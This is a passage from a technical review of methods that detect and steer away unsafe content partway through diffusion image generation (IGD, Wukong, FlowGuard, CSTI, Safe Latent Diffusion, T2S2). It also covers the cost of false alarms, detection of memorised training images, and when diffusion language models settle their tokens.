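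The labels are a weakness because Yang and colleagues count every I2P prompt as unsafe, whatever image it produces, although Liu, Zhang and Long found that most images from these prompts are safe.

### Wukong

The detector of Liu, Zhang and Long, Wukong, uses labels based on the images themselves. It runs inside SDXL, a larger model with the same noise schedule as Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Run nine steps and most of the tenth, to about t = 0.84.
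2. Pause just before the network's last cross-attention layer.
3. Use the layer's existing weights to match positions in the image to seven fixed words for types of harm, such as "violence" and "sexual", instead of to the words of the prompt.
4. Have a small trained network turn the matched features into a probability for each type, and stop the run if the highest one exceeds 0.5.

The team wrote 7,640 prompts with the help of a language model and generated ten images for each. GPT-4o-mini labelled the images, a second moderation model cross-checked the labels, and the team checked about 10% by hand. Wukong's accuracy was 94.5% on held-out prompts from this set, 92.3% on another set called CoPro, and 85.8% on I2P. The team gives no false-alarm rate.

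Wukong took 1.9 seconds to decide whether an image was unsafe, compared with over 10 seconds for generating the image and checking it afterwards. The paper's timings for each component add up to only 7.9 seconds for a full image, so Wukong is probably about four times as fast, rather than the claimed more than five times. Wukong also depends on the U-Net, the type of network in older Stable Diffusion models, so it can't be applied directly to newer transformers.

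### FlowGuard

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, wanted one detector for many generators. Latents differ in shape and meaning from model to model, so FlowGuard first turns them into small pictures:

1. Run 20 of 50 steps. This reaches t = 0.70 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and t = 0.82 in a model with a shift of 3.
2. Multiply the noisy latent by a fixed matrix and add a constant, which gives a rough 128×128 picture.
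3. Remove the high spatial frequencies, where noise drowns out the image most.
4. Give the result to an image classifier, and stop the run if the estimated chance of unsafe content is at least 0.5.

Only the matrix is specific to a generator, and it is fitted to pairs of latents and decoded images, so a new generator needs no new safety labels. As few as 100 pairs were enough to give recognisable pictures.

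The classifier trains on easy images first, then harder ones. It starts with pictures from steps 30 to 49, which are nearly clean, and moves in four stages to steps 20 to 30. An extra penalty discourages it from changing its prediction between steps of the same run. Without the easy-to-hard order, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.78 and fell to 0.67 on nearly finished images, where the full method reached 0.95.

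The data came from about 4,000 prompts and nine generators. An AI model labelled the training images, and people labelled the test images. On the five generators used in training, FlowGuard's accuracy was 86–91% and it caught 88–94% of unsafe images. On the four unfamiliar generators, accuracy was 74–89%. Accuracy fell mainly because FlowGuard missed more unsafe images, including about a third of those from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply false-alarm rates of roughly 8–21% on familiar generators and 8–28% on unfamiliar ones.

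Stopping generation after an alarm at step 20 of 50 saves 60% of the steps. The team also reports that the matrix cuts decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 seconds. The usual time saving is probably smaller, because ordinary decoding of an SDXL image took only 0.46 seconds in the Wukong tests.

FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent rather than the clean-image estimate. The estimate seems a better input, because the sampler has already computed it and it contains much less noise.

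### Comparisons on newer models

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector called CSTI and retests IGD and Wukong alongside it. CSTI uses the difference in activations between guidance's two runs of the network, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It summarises this difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Each generator and type of harm needs its own classifier, trained on 144 unsafe and 256 safe examples.

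The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged over nudity and violence:

| Generator | Network type | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 91% | 84% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 87% | 87% | 95% |
| SDXL | U-Net | 84% | 80% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Transformer | 76% | 78% | 92% |
| Z-Image | Transformer | 80% | 76% | 96% |

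IGD and Wukong perform worse on transformers, though Wukong had to be adapted to run on them. The comparison didn't include FlowGuard. Stopping at step 15 cut generation time by 61–72%, from 62 seconds to 23 for Z-Image.

False alarms are more common on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On 1,600 such prompts, IGD wrongly flagged about 16%, Wukong 18–20% and CSTI 5–8%, even after all three had been adapted with 200 similar examples.

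*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a prompt check with a check of the clean-image estimate after 44–50% of the steps. The tests covered pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters, using five recent generators that take 9 to 20 steps. The estimate check's F1 score was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a classifier on the finished image, so about halfway through a run, the estimate contains nearly all the information needed to detect these categories.

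### The picture or the prompt

The way a detector's accuracy changes from step to step suggests what it is using. A detector that relies on the emerging picture should become more accurate as the picture gets clearer, and FlowGuard and InGuard's estimate check both do. IGD, however, was most accurate at step 5, when the picture was least clear. Its accuracy was 91% at that step, fell to 81% at step 15, and was back at 90% at step 50.

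The prompt's effect on the predicted noise is a likely explanation. Early in a run, the predicted noise partly reflects the average of all the images that fit the prompt. Later, it also reflects the details of the individual image, which vary from run to run. If the runs also shared a seed, the differences between them at an early step would come from the prompt alone.

In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one detector on the noisy latent, one on the prompt's encoding, and one on both. In the early steps, the latent-only detector performed close to chance. Averaged over all steps, it caught 67% of ordinary unsafe prompts, compared with 89% for the prompt-only detector and 99% for the combined one. A more powerful detector might find more in the latent, but the result makes it doubtful that IGD's 91% at step 5 comes from the image forming there.

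IGD could be responding partly to writing style, since I2P prompts often name artists and rendering styles, while COCO captions plainly describe photographs. But it must also be responding to some of the subject matter, though that too is in the prompt, because it still reached 90% on 4chan web forum prompts that researchers had selected for having sentence structures similar to COCO captions.

The same problem affects the comparison by Li, Wu and colleagues, who count a prompt as unsafe whether or not it produces an unsafe image. One of their collections, MMA-Diffusion, contains prompts optimised to attack older models. When Wang and colleagues ran such prompts on their five recent generators, only 1–26% of the images were pornographic. Blocking a malicious prompt may be sensible even when the prompt would have failed, but a prompt classifier can do that before generation starts. InGuard's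 prompt classifier, a small network on top of the generator's own text encoder, graded the severity of pornographic and gory prompts with 93–96% accuracy.

A simple control would settle the matter:

1. Choose borderline prompts for which some seeds give safe images and others unsafe ones.
2. Generate about 100 images for each prompt, and save the detector's score at every step.
3. Label the finished images without looking at the scores.
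4. For each prompt separately, calculate how often an unsafe run scored higher than a safe one, counting ties as half.

A detector that uses only the prompt gets 0.5 on this test at every step, because it gives all runs of the same prompt the same score. A detector starts to use the picture at the step where its test result rises above 0.5.

As with the preference probes, pooling prompts hides whether a detector can tell safe from unsafe runs of the same prompt. Suppose half of all prompts give unsafe images 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time. A detector that only identifies which half a prompt belongs to classifies 90% of runs correctly and has an AUC of 0.90, where AUC is the chance that a random unsafe run scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counted as half. But it gives every run of the same prompt the same score, so it can't tell which of them will be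 unsafe.

None of these teams reports a within-prompt score, which would measure how well a detector separates safe from unsafe images generated from the same prompt. Liu, Zhang and Long could calculate one, because they have ten labelled images per prompt and 54% of the images are unsafe. They show two images from the same suggestive prompt, one safe and one sexual, but give only overall results. Wukong's score was already above 0.7 in all three datasets at the first step, when the state is still almost pure noise, so the prompt probably explains part of its performance. Because the labels come from the images, the rise over the next nine steps may well reflect the image itself, but only a within-prompt score can confirm this.

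### Nudity, violence, symbols and lettering

Nudity and violence seem about equally easy to detect early. On average across the five generators, at a 5% false-alarm rate, IGD detected 83% of nudity prompts and 84% of violence prompts, Wukong 83% and 79%, and CSTI 96% and 92%. The source of the prompts made more difference. CSTI detected 97–100% of violence prompts from an automated attack, but only 83–92% of those in I2P.

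Hateful content has had much less testing. IGD's best category was hate, with 96% accuracy and no false alarms at 95% detection, but the test had only 47 hateful prompts. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the false-alarm rate on the same category was 30%. A hateful prompt also doesn't always produce a visible symbol, so these figures are weak evidence of how well IGD detects swastikas or similar emblems. Wukong and FlowGuard include hate among their labels, but their papers don't report separate results for it. Wang and colleagues left hateful content for future work.

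Theory suggests that early checks will miss small symbols. If half of the images contained the hateful emblem of 12×12 pixels from the earlier example, even an ideal detector that knew exactly where to look would be right with probability Φ(3·(1 − t)/t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 64% at IGD's noise level of 0.89, 72% at Wukong's 0.84, and 90% at t = 0.70, where FlowGuard checks Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the nude figure of 20,000 pixels, the 3 becomes 35, and the detector would almost never be wrong at these levels. The numbers would differ for latents, but the emblem should still be harder to detect than the figure.

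FlowGuard is also limited by the size of its pictures, which are only 128 pixels wide. An emblem or a line of lettering 24 pixels high in a 1024-pixel image shrinks to 3 pixels, which would be too small to make out even without noise. A text filter may catch a hateful slogan that the user asked for, because the words are in the prompt, but checking the finished image is the most reliable way to find a symbol that the model added by itself.

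According to *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026), harmful content from a text prompt enters the image in the first few steps, whereas harmful content from a reference picture keeps entering during most of the run. A single early check is therefore less suited to editing an existing picture than to generating one from text.

### False alarms when misuse is rare

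The detectors' tests use roughly as many unsafe cases as safe ones, but most people who use an image generator are not trying to make anything harmful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and a detector catches 95% of the unsafe requests and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It would stop 95 unsafe runs and 495 safe ones, so only 16% of the runs it stopped would be unsafe.

If the check comes after a fifth of the steps, each stopped run saves 80% of its computation, and total computation falls by 4.7%. Stopping unsafe runs accounts for less than 0.8 percentage points of that, and the rest comes from stopping runs that would have produced harmless images. But the computation per harmless image delivered rises by 0.3% compared with finishing every run and filtering perfectly at the end.

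| Share of requests that are unsafe | Stopped runs that are truly unsafe | Denoising computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 11% |
| 50% | 95% | 40% |

Early stopping therefore makes sense for accounts or services with a lot of abuse, and much less for ordinary traffic.

These figures assume a good detector. At IGD's published rates of 95% detection and 26% false alarms, fewer than 4% of the stopped runs would be unsafe. A threshold can also miss its target false-alarm rate. Li, Wu and colleagues set thresholds on 200 safe prompts with a target of 7.5%. Single-step versions of CSTI then flagged 10–16% of new safe prompts, while the version that combined three steps flagged 4%.

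A second check removes most of the false alarms. Suppose flagged runs continue to the halfway point, where another detector also catches 95% of unsafe images and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the two detectors make independent errors, together they stop 90 unsafe runs and 25 harmless ones. The saving in computation drops to 0.6%, but 78% of the stopped runs are now unsafe, and only 0.25% of safe requests fail.

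Assuming that the two detectors make independent errors is optimistic, since detectors that both rely on the prompt will make many of the same mistakes. For example, a request for a medical illustration could trigger a false alarm in both. The second check should therefore rely on the image as much as possible, for example by applying a strong image classifier to the decoded clean-image estimate. This check can be slow and use a lot of compute because it runs on only 6% of requests. A check of the finished image is still necessary to catch unsafe runs that the early detector misses. An early alarm may also leave time to change the image instead of stopping the run.

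### Copied training images

Image models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which can violate copyright or privacy. Here an alarm at the very first step is possible. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) measures the size of the difference between the noise predicted with the prompt and with an empty prompt. On the scale used here, that difference equals

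((1 − t)/t) · (estimate with empty prompt − estimate with prompt)

where both estimates are clean-image estimates. With an empty prompt, the early estimate is close to the average of all images. An ordinary prompt gives another blurry average, not very far away. A prompt that the model has tied to one training image gives a sharp copy of that image, so the difference is large. If the ordinary estimate contains a tenth of the variance of a finished image, the difference for the copy is √10, or about 3.2, times as large. Stable Diffusion treats its first state as t = 0.94, so the factor in front is small but not zero.

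This seems to conflict with the theory of Biroli and colleagues, in which a run is drawn to a particular training image only late, during collapse. But in that theory the run could end at any of many training images, and the state has to provide enough evidence to rule out all but one, whereas a prompt tied to a single image has already ruled out the others.

Newer work supports this explanation. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) shows that copying begins when the initial estimate accurately reproduces the training image, and that guidance then amplifies this reproduction. With g = 7.5, the guided estimate lies 7.5 times as far from the average image as the copy does. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) applies the first-step signal to a model that generates chest X-rays, and links copying to the blanks left in medical reports when patients' details are removed. Prompts with these blanks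 give nearly identical images whatever the seed.

Copying is thus detectable and settled from the start of generation, even with new starting noise. A detector that uses only the prompt's influence works well here because the seed hardly matters. The same detector can't distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones when a borderline prompt can produce either, depending on the seed.

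## Changing the course of generation before harmful content forms

When a check finds signs of harmful content partway through a run, the service can stop the run, restart from new noise, return to a higher noise level and continue from there, steer the remaining steps away from the content, or edit the network's internal features. Stopping always works, but whether the other options work depends on how settled the content is and whether it can still be changed. For Stable Diffusion, most evidence favours starting to steer within the first third of the steps, though often after the first step.

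### The options and when they can work

| Option | When it can remove the content | What happens to the composition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | At any step | The user gets no image |
| Restart from new noise | If the prompt often gives safe images | Lost |
| Go back and continue again | If safe outcomes are still common from the noisier state | Keeps what was committed there |
| Steer over some steps | While the content is still changeable | Depends on when steering starts |
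| Edit internal features | While the content is still changeable | Depends on when editing starts |

In the earlier bus-stop example, continuing again from t = 0.85 with the same prompt would still produce the knife, but changing the prompt prevented it. At t = 0.45, changing the prompt no longer worked, so the service would have to stop the run or return to a state noisy enough to allow other outcomes.

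One way to steer generation is to edit the network's internal features. *DTVI* (2026), for example, compares the cross-attention features that unsafe and safe prompts produce at each step and layer. During generation, it weakens the part of the features that points in the unsafe direction.

### Going back and continuing again

Suppose a run looks unsafe at t = 0.75, and 90% of continuations from that state are unsafe. Continuing again from there gives a safe result 10% of the time, so it takes 10 tries on average. If only 30% of continuations from t = 0.90 are unsafe, going back to t = 0.90 succeeds 70% of the time and takes about 1.4 tries on average.

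The table gives the extra cost in a 40-step run with a shift of 3, if the service checks each finished image and 20% of images from new noise are unsafe:

| Continue from | Unsafe continuations | Average tries | Steps per try | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, t = 0.75 | 90% | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Noisier state, t = 0.90 | 30% | 1.4 | 30 | 43 |
| New noise | 20% | 1.25 | 40 | 50 |

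Going back takes much less compute than continuing from the current state, but only slightly less than a full restart. Its main advantage is that the new image keeps whatever had settled by t = 0.90. Anything that settled between 0.90 and 0.75 can change, including parts the user liked.

The service can save the noisier state during the run, or make one by adding noise to the current state. To go from noise level t up to u, it calculates

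x_u = ((1 − u)/(1 − t))·x_t + √(u² − ((1 − u)·t/(1 − t))²)·ε

For t = 0.75 and u = 0.90, this is 0.4·x_t + 0.85·ε. With a perfect model and a stochastic sampler, reusing the saved state and adding fresh noise to it have the same average chance of success on the first try. For repeated tries, adding fresh noise each time is better because the saved state may already make an unsafe image very likely. Suppose a quarter of saved states lead to unsafe images 90% of the time and the rest do so 10% of the time. The average chance of an unsafe image is still 30%, but retrying from the same saved state takes 3.3 tries on average, compared with 1.4 when fresh noise is added each time. A deterministic sampler needs the added noise in any case.

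Going back to an earlier step and generating again is inefficient when the prompt is for harmful content. If 95% of a prompt's images are unsafe, a full restart takes 20 tries on average to produce a safe one, and going only part of the way back takes at least as many.

Large content is also harder to remove without losing the rest of the picture. If images with and without the 12×12 emblem from earlier are equally common, the two-outcome formula gives a 40% chance of removing it by going back to t = 0.86. The nude figure of 20,000 pixels requires going back to t = 0.99 for the same chance, and that much noise destroys almost all of the original composition.

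A restart can also keep the starting noise and change the prompt. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, do this in a method called T2S2:

1. Run up to ten steps, and use CLIP at each one to compare the clean-image estimate with a list of banned concepts.
2. At the first step where the similarity to any concept exceeds 0.19, adjust the numbers that encode the prompt so that the estimate moves away from that concept.
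3. Restart from the same noise with the adjusted prompt, and repeat for up to three or five rounds.

They tested it on P4D, a collection of prompts that researchers had optimised to produce prohibited images. With up to five rounds, the share of images with nudity fell from 73% to 5% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 45% to 6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The median time for these prompts ranged from 1.9 to 7.1 seconds, depending on how many rounds and adjustments the team allowed. For harmless prompts it stayed at 1.8–1.9 seconds, but the median doesn't show the delay for the few that trigger a false alarm.

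### Safe Latent Diffusion and its delayed start

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced an early and influential steering method. At each step, the network predicts the noise three times: with an empty prompt, with the user's prompt, and with a list of unwanted concepts such as "violence" and "nudity". The sampler then uses

guided noise = n_empty + g·(n_prompt − n_empty − γ)

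γ = μ·(n_unsafe − n_empty)

Each value in the latent has its own weight μ. The weight is zero unless a comparison of the two predictions suggests that the prompt is pulling towards the unwanted concepts, and it can't exceed 1. (The paper's formula has "max" where this limit requires "min".)

The method waits a few steps before it applies γ, so that the composition can form first. The team recommends a delay of 5 to 20 steps for a run of about 50, and never more than half the run. A momentum term accumulates the unsafe direction during the delay, so once steering starts, it acts more strongly on unsafe content that already fills much of the picture.

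They tested four settings with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the collection of risky prompts, and measured FID on harmless captions:

| Setting | Delay in steps | Noise level at start | Unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 0.77 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.84 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.87 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0.94 | 9% | 18.76 |

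The table doesn't isolate the effect of the delay, because the strength rises from 200 to 5,000 as the delay shrinks. Most of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, since the team estimates that the classifiers wrongly flag about that share of images.

The method is much weaker against prompts optimised to produce nudity. When Sakurai and colleagues tested it on P4D with the same model, the maximum setting lowered the rate only from 73% to 66%, and the medium setting raised it to 80%.

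### Steering with an external classifier

Safe Latent Diffusion relies on what the generator itself has learned about unsafe content. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, use CLIP as an external check instead. At every step, their sampler decodes the clean-image estimate and measures its similarity to the words "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" and "harmful". If the highest similarity is at least 0.23, the sampler shifts the estimate in a direction that lowers the similarity, then uses the shifted estimate to calculate the next state. The timing of these corrections therefore depends on the similarity score rather than a fixed window of steps.

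On about 16,000 images from I2P prompts, the share with any detected nudity fell from 15.93% to 5.26%. ESD, a method that fine-tunes the generator to forget a concept, reached 3.98%. For prompts tagged as sexual, the rate fell from 24.7% to 10.3%.

The improvement was much smaller on a classifier for general unsafe content, which flagged 27.9% of images, down from 30.8%. Another version, using the list of concepts from Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, reduced nudity to 6.6% but raised the share of generally unsafe images to 35.9%. That list covers only sexual content, and the team suggests that lower image quality may have made some pictures look disturbing. Tests of steering therefore also need to cover types of harm that the steering doesn't target.

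### Early or late

Several newer methods steer most strongly at the start of generation. Kim et al. (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow (Sgf)*, push the state away from a set of unsafe examples. According to their analysis, the push should be strong within an early window and fade to zero outside it, and early steps also worked better in their experiments. *SP-Guard* (2025) limits guidance in later steps to protect image quality, since the prompt mainly influences the early ones.

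Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, derive a similar schedule from Bayes' rule. They ask what the velocity would be if every unsafe image were excluded from the average, and approximate the change as

Δv = (t/(1 − t))·∇g/(1 − g)

Here g is a detector's estimate of the chance that the image is unsafe, and ∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest. The factor t/(1 − t) is 19 at t = 0.95, 3 at t = 0.75 and 0.33 at t = 0.25, so the push weakens as t falls, without a separate rule. The formula applies the detector to the average image, which is a weakness at high noise, where the push is strongest, because the average of a clothed and an unclothed figure may look like neither.

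Other work recommends waiting before intervening. A negative prompt names what the image should not contain. According to *VSF* (2025), Ban and colleagues found in 2024 that it acts with a delay, cancelling content that has already begun to form, and that starting it too early could produce the unwanted concept. *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) recommends starting guidance at step 15 of 50 to preserve the main structure of the image, and says guidance no longer works after two thirds of the steps. Those points are t = 0.77 and t = 0.48 on Stable Diffusion's usual schedule. *SafeCtrl* (2025) suppresses content mainly in later steps because its detector can't locate the content reliably before then.

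*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also reports that editing features at later timesteps has a stronger effect on safety and changes the image more visibly. But it is unclear what the comparison varied, because safety often improved "with later timesteps" even without editing. If the number of generation steps also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edit's timing.

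These recommendations conflict less than the words "early" and "late" suggest. Starting at t = 0.77 is later than starting at the first step, but it still leaves 70% of a 50-step run. The methods also have different aims. Intervening early can change the subject or pose, while intervening later keeps the pose and changes what covers the body.

Two tests outside safety suggest that guiding generation for a short window can be enough. *TextGuider* (2025), which improves lettering in images, beat an earlier method with 10 guided steps out of 100. Guiding 50 to 75 steps made the text less accurate. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Object-Conditioned Energy-Based Attention Map Alignment in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adjusted the latent to correct objects and colours. Their examples look best with 25 adjusted steps and show artifacts with 50.

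The best window may also differ from prompt to prompt. *SafeGuide* argues that unsafe content emerges at different phases for different prompts, so a fixed schedule alters harmless images too much and harmful ones too little. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small controller to choose the direction and strength of the push at selected steps. The controller never pushes any value by more than the prompt contributes in the unsafe direction. In T2S2's tests, acting at the first violation balanced safety and computing time better than acting at a fixed step.

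### Why a later change can match the prompt better

Grimal, Le Borgne and Ferret (2025), in *Text-to-Image Alignment in Denoising-Based Models through Step Selection*, report that changing the latent later works better than changing it at the start. This may seem to contradict the evidence that layout settles early. Their aim was to make every object in the prompt appear. They paused the run once and adjusted the latent 50 times, so that each object had a strong attention map that overlapped little with the others. They then counted the images that showed everything the prompt requested, using 300 prompts of each kind and 16 images per prompt:

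| Steps done (of 50) | Noise level | Two objects | Three objects | Two coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 45.4% | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| 0 | 0.93 | 58.8% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 65.1% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 65.8% | 23.1% | 8.7% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 66.4% | 25.4% | 8.4% |
| 16 | 0.74 | 64.8% | 23.7% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 61.8% | 22.2% | 6.7% |

"Later" here means after roughly a fifth of the run, at t = 0.80 to 0.85. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has already fixed the car's setting by then, but a missing object can evidently still appear within an established scene. Waiting even longer makes the change less effective.

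One reason not to start immediately is that the correction follows the attention maps, which give little indication of where an object will be when the state is almost pure noise. Another is that an early change may not last. A stochastic sampler amplifies a change made near the point where two outcomes split but shrinks one made well before it, as it does with random noise. While noise dominates the state, the change shrinks roughly in proportion to t/(1 − t), so a change made at t = 0.95 has lost about four fifths of its size by t = 0.80.

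Repeated small pushes can make up for this loss. When the team also guided the steps after the main change, the best time for that change moved earlier, to step 2 (t = 0.91). But a later change left fewer steps to guide, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of acting early.

A deterministic sampler should preserve more of an early change, which fits the team's choice of the third of 28 steps (t = 0.97) for Stable Diffusion 3. But they tried only the first five steps, with 80 images for each step and type of prompt, so that experiment can't show when it becomes too late to make a change.

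Grimal and colleagues also conclude that colours need to be changed earlier than objects. The table supports this, but the differences are small. The more useful result for safety is that the best time to intervene depends on what has to change. Adding a missing object is a different task from removing a harmful one, so these noise levels are only a starting point for a safety method.

### How removed content can return

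Steering usually leaves the user's prompt in place, so once steering ends, every remaining step again moves the image towards what the prompt describes. *DTVI* describes this problem for prompts that only imply nudity, where the unsafe meaning that remains after a text edit changes the image over many steps.

The two-outcome formula shows how long steering has to last. Suppose it has moved the run to a typical safe state, and the difference between the safe and unsafe versions is large (Λ = 100). The table gives the chance that the finished image stays safe if the sampler then returns to the original prompt:

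| Steering ends at | Steps done (of 40, shift of 3) | Prompt gives 50% unsafe images | Prompt gives 99% unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.90 | 10 | 92% | 11% |
| t = 0.85 | 14 | 99.8% | 84% |
| t = 0.80 | 17 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At t = 0.90, the image is likely to stay safe under a borderline prompt, but harmful content will usually return under an explicit one. Seven more steps are enough to prevent that. Guidance towards the original prompt would make this content more likely to return, so a real model may need longer. Smaller content also needs a longer window because it settles at lower noise.

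In Yi and colleagues' experiment with swapped end markers, the early choice of object remained after they switched the markers back. This suggests that a change can persist even when the original prompt is restored. But the result concerns an object's overall shape, and clothing or a small symbol may be easier to change back.

The service can prevent the original prompt from restoring harmful content by keeping a safe replacement prompt until the end of the run. T2S2 also keeps its adjusted prompt throughout. If the service has to switch back to the original prompt, it should keep steering until that prompt can no longer restore the content.

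Small pushes may not be able to steer generation away from harmful content when a model takes very few steps. In a simple one-dimensional model by Choi and Yoon, they steer most runs to the safe outcome with 20 steps, but with two steps, the unchanged pull of the prompt can still carry runs to the unsafe one. Choi and Yoon therefore edit the velocity itself. With this edit, a four-step model still produced images with nudity for 15.2% of the prompts in one collection of attacks and 7.5% in another.

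### Damage to harmless images

Steering every run also changes images that would have been harmless anyway. *SafeCFG* (2024) points out that plain negative guidance pushes equally hard on harmless and unwanted concepts, which lowers the quality of harmless images. The most direct way to measure this is to generate two images from each harmless prompt, using the same noise with and without the safety method, and compare the pairs.

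Sakurai and colleagues did this while removing one cartoon character at a time. For prompts about other characters, T2S2 changed the images by an average LPIPS distance of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting. An AI judge recognised the other characters in 80% of images with T2S2, 63% with Safe Latent Diffusion at that setting and 84% with no safety method. An average of 0.03 could mean that every image changed slightly, or that 5% of images changed by 0.6 and the rest not at all, so the share of images that change substantially is also worth reporting.

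The sampler of Carvajal Reyes and colleagues had little effect on images generated from 500 harmless captions. The CLIP similarity between image and prompt fell from 0.320 to 0.317, and the average aesthetic score fell from 5.08 to 5.00. On I2P prompts, where the sampler intervenes more often, the aesthetic score fell from 5.09 to 4.69.

FID can detect a general decline in quality, but what a score means depends on the reference images. Sakurai and colleagues say they used real photographs, yet one method they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 2.78. Schramowski and colleagues measured 14.43 for the same model with no safety method. The lower score probably comes from a comparison with the unprotected model's own images, in which case it measures how much the method changed the output, not the quality of the images.

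Human comparisons can also mislead. Schramowski and colleagues report that people slightly preferred the steered images, based on people rating them at least as good as the unsteered ones about 63% of the time. That figure includes ties. If 30% of comparisons were ties, the steered images would have won 33% and lost 37%.

Suppressing harmful content only in the region where it appears better preserves image quality and prompt match. In *SafeCtrl*'s tests, suppression over the whole image removed slightly more nudity but gave much worse FID and prompt-match scores than suppression only where the detector found nudity. Banning more concepts can reduce quality further. When Sakurai and colleagues added Picasso's style to a list of nudity and two cartoon characters, FID on harmless captions worsened from 12.8 to 27.2.

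### Setting the intervention window

A developer can make the decisions in this order:

1. Generate a few dozen images from each of several risky prompts. If a prompt usually gives safe images, going back or restarting is practical. If nearly all its images are unsafe, refuse the request or steer the run.
2. Use the resampling test to find where the content becomes committed. Then switch to a safe prompt at different noise levels to find where the content stops being changeable. Steering has to start before that point.
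3. Begin with an early start and delay it until the unsafe rate rises. The latest start that still works preserves the most composition.
4. End steering at several noise levels, return to the original prompt, and continue each state with fresh noise. Choose an end point after which the content stays away.
5. Reduce the strength until the unsafe rate starts to rise, then go back to the previous setting.
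6. Convert the window to the steps of the sampler in use. A four-step sampler with even spacing calls the network at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so a window from 0.95 to 0.80 would contain no steps at all.
7. Keep a check on the finished image for anything that steering misses.

The following results point to a poor setting:

| Test result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A later start leaves the unsafe rate unchanged and keeps harmless images closer to the originals | Steering starts too early |
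| The content keeps its outline, and a stronger push adds artifacts without removing it | Steering starts too late |
| The clean-image estimate looks safe when steering ends, but the finished image is unsafe | Steering ends too early |
| An earlier end leaves the unsafe rate unchanged and reduces artifacts | Steering lasts too long |
| Half the strength gives the same unsafe rate and changes harmless images less | Steering is too strong |
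| A random push of the same size lowers the unsafe rate just as much | The method is damaging images in general, not removing the content |

The final test should use new prompts and enough images to tell the settings apart. With 1,000 images, an unsafe rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a window with a 4% unsafe rate may be no better than one with 5%.

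## When diffusion language models settle their answers

Most current diffusion language models start from a row of hidden words instead of random noise, and reveal a few words at each step. Text has no coarse-to-fine order of frequencies, so what settles first depends on the model's confidence and the rule for revealing words. A revealed word usually stays to the end, so a few early words can settle an answer or a refusal well before the response is complete.

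### How masked text diffusion works

These models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer hides each token of a text with probability t, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The noise level t is therefore the share of tokens that are hidden. Generation starts at t = 1, with the prompt visible and the whole response hidden, and repeats these steps:

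1. The network predicts a probability for every possible token at every hidden position.
2. A rule selects a few positions, usually those with the highest confidence (the probability of the most likely token).
3. The sampler writes the predicted tokens there and leaves the other positions hidden.

A static rule reveals a fixed number of tokens per step. A dynamic rule reveals every token whose confidence exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, or the single most confident one if none does. Papers on text call a revealed token "committed". This report keeps its earlier definition, that an answer is committed when nearly all fresh continuations agree on it, because this can happen while the answer's position is still hidden.

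In an invented example, the prompt is "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" and the response has five positions. With a threshold of 0.9, the run might go like this:

| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (0.58) | 12 (0.88) | visible |
| 2 | − (0.93) | visible | visible |
| 3 | 5 (0.55) | 5 (0.86) | 5 (0.97) |
| 4 | = (0.97) | visible | visible |
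| 5 | 8 (0.61) | 7 (0.64) | 7 (0.95) |

The result is "12 − 5 = 7". Given the same predictions, a static rule that reveals three tokens per step would have revealed "=", "−" and "8" in the first step. The answer would then stay 8, and the model might complete the sum as "13 − 5 = 8".

### Which words settle first

Most of the research uses LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, and Dream, a diffusion model converted from an ordinary language model. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, hid 40% of the tokens in short passages and recorded LLaDA's predictions over 32 steps. On average, the top prediction stopped changing after 3.4 steps for numbers, 4.1 for nouns, 4.5 for verbs, and about 5 for function words and punctuation.

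This order may not hold when a model writes a whole response, because 60% of each passage was visible from the start. A stable prediction could also be wrong. In one run, predictions that never changed were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for those that settled at steps 5 to 9.

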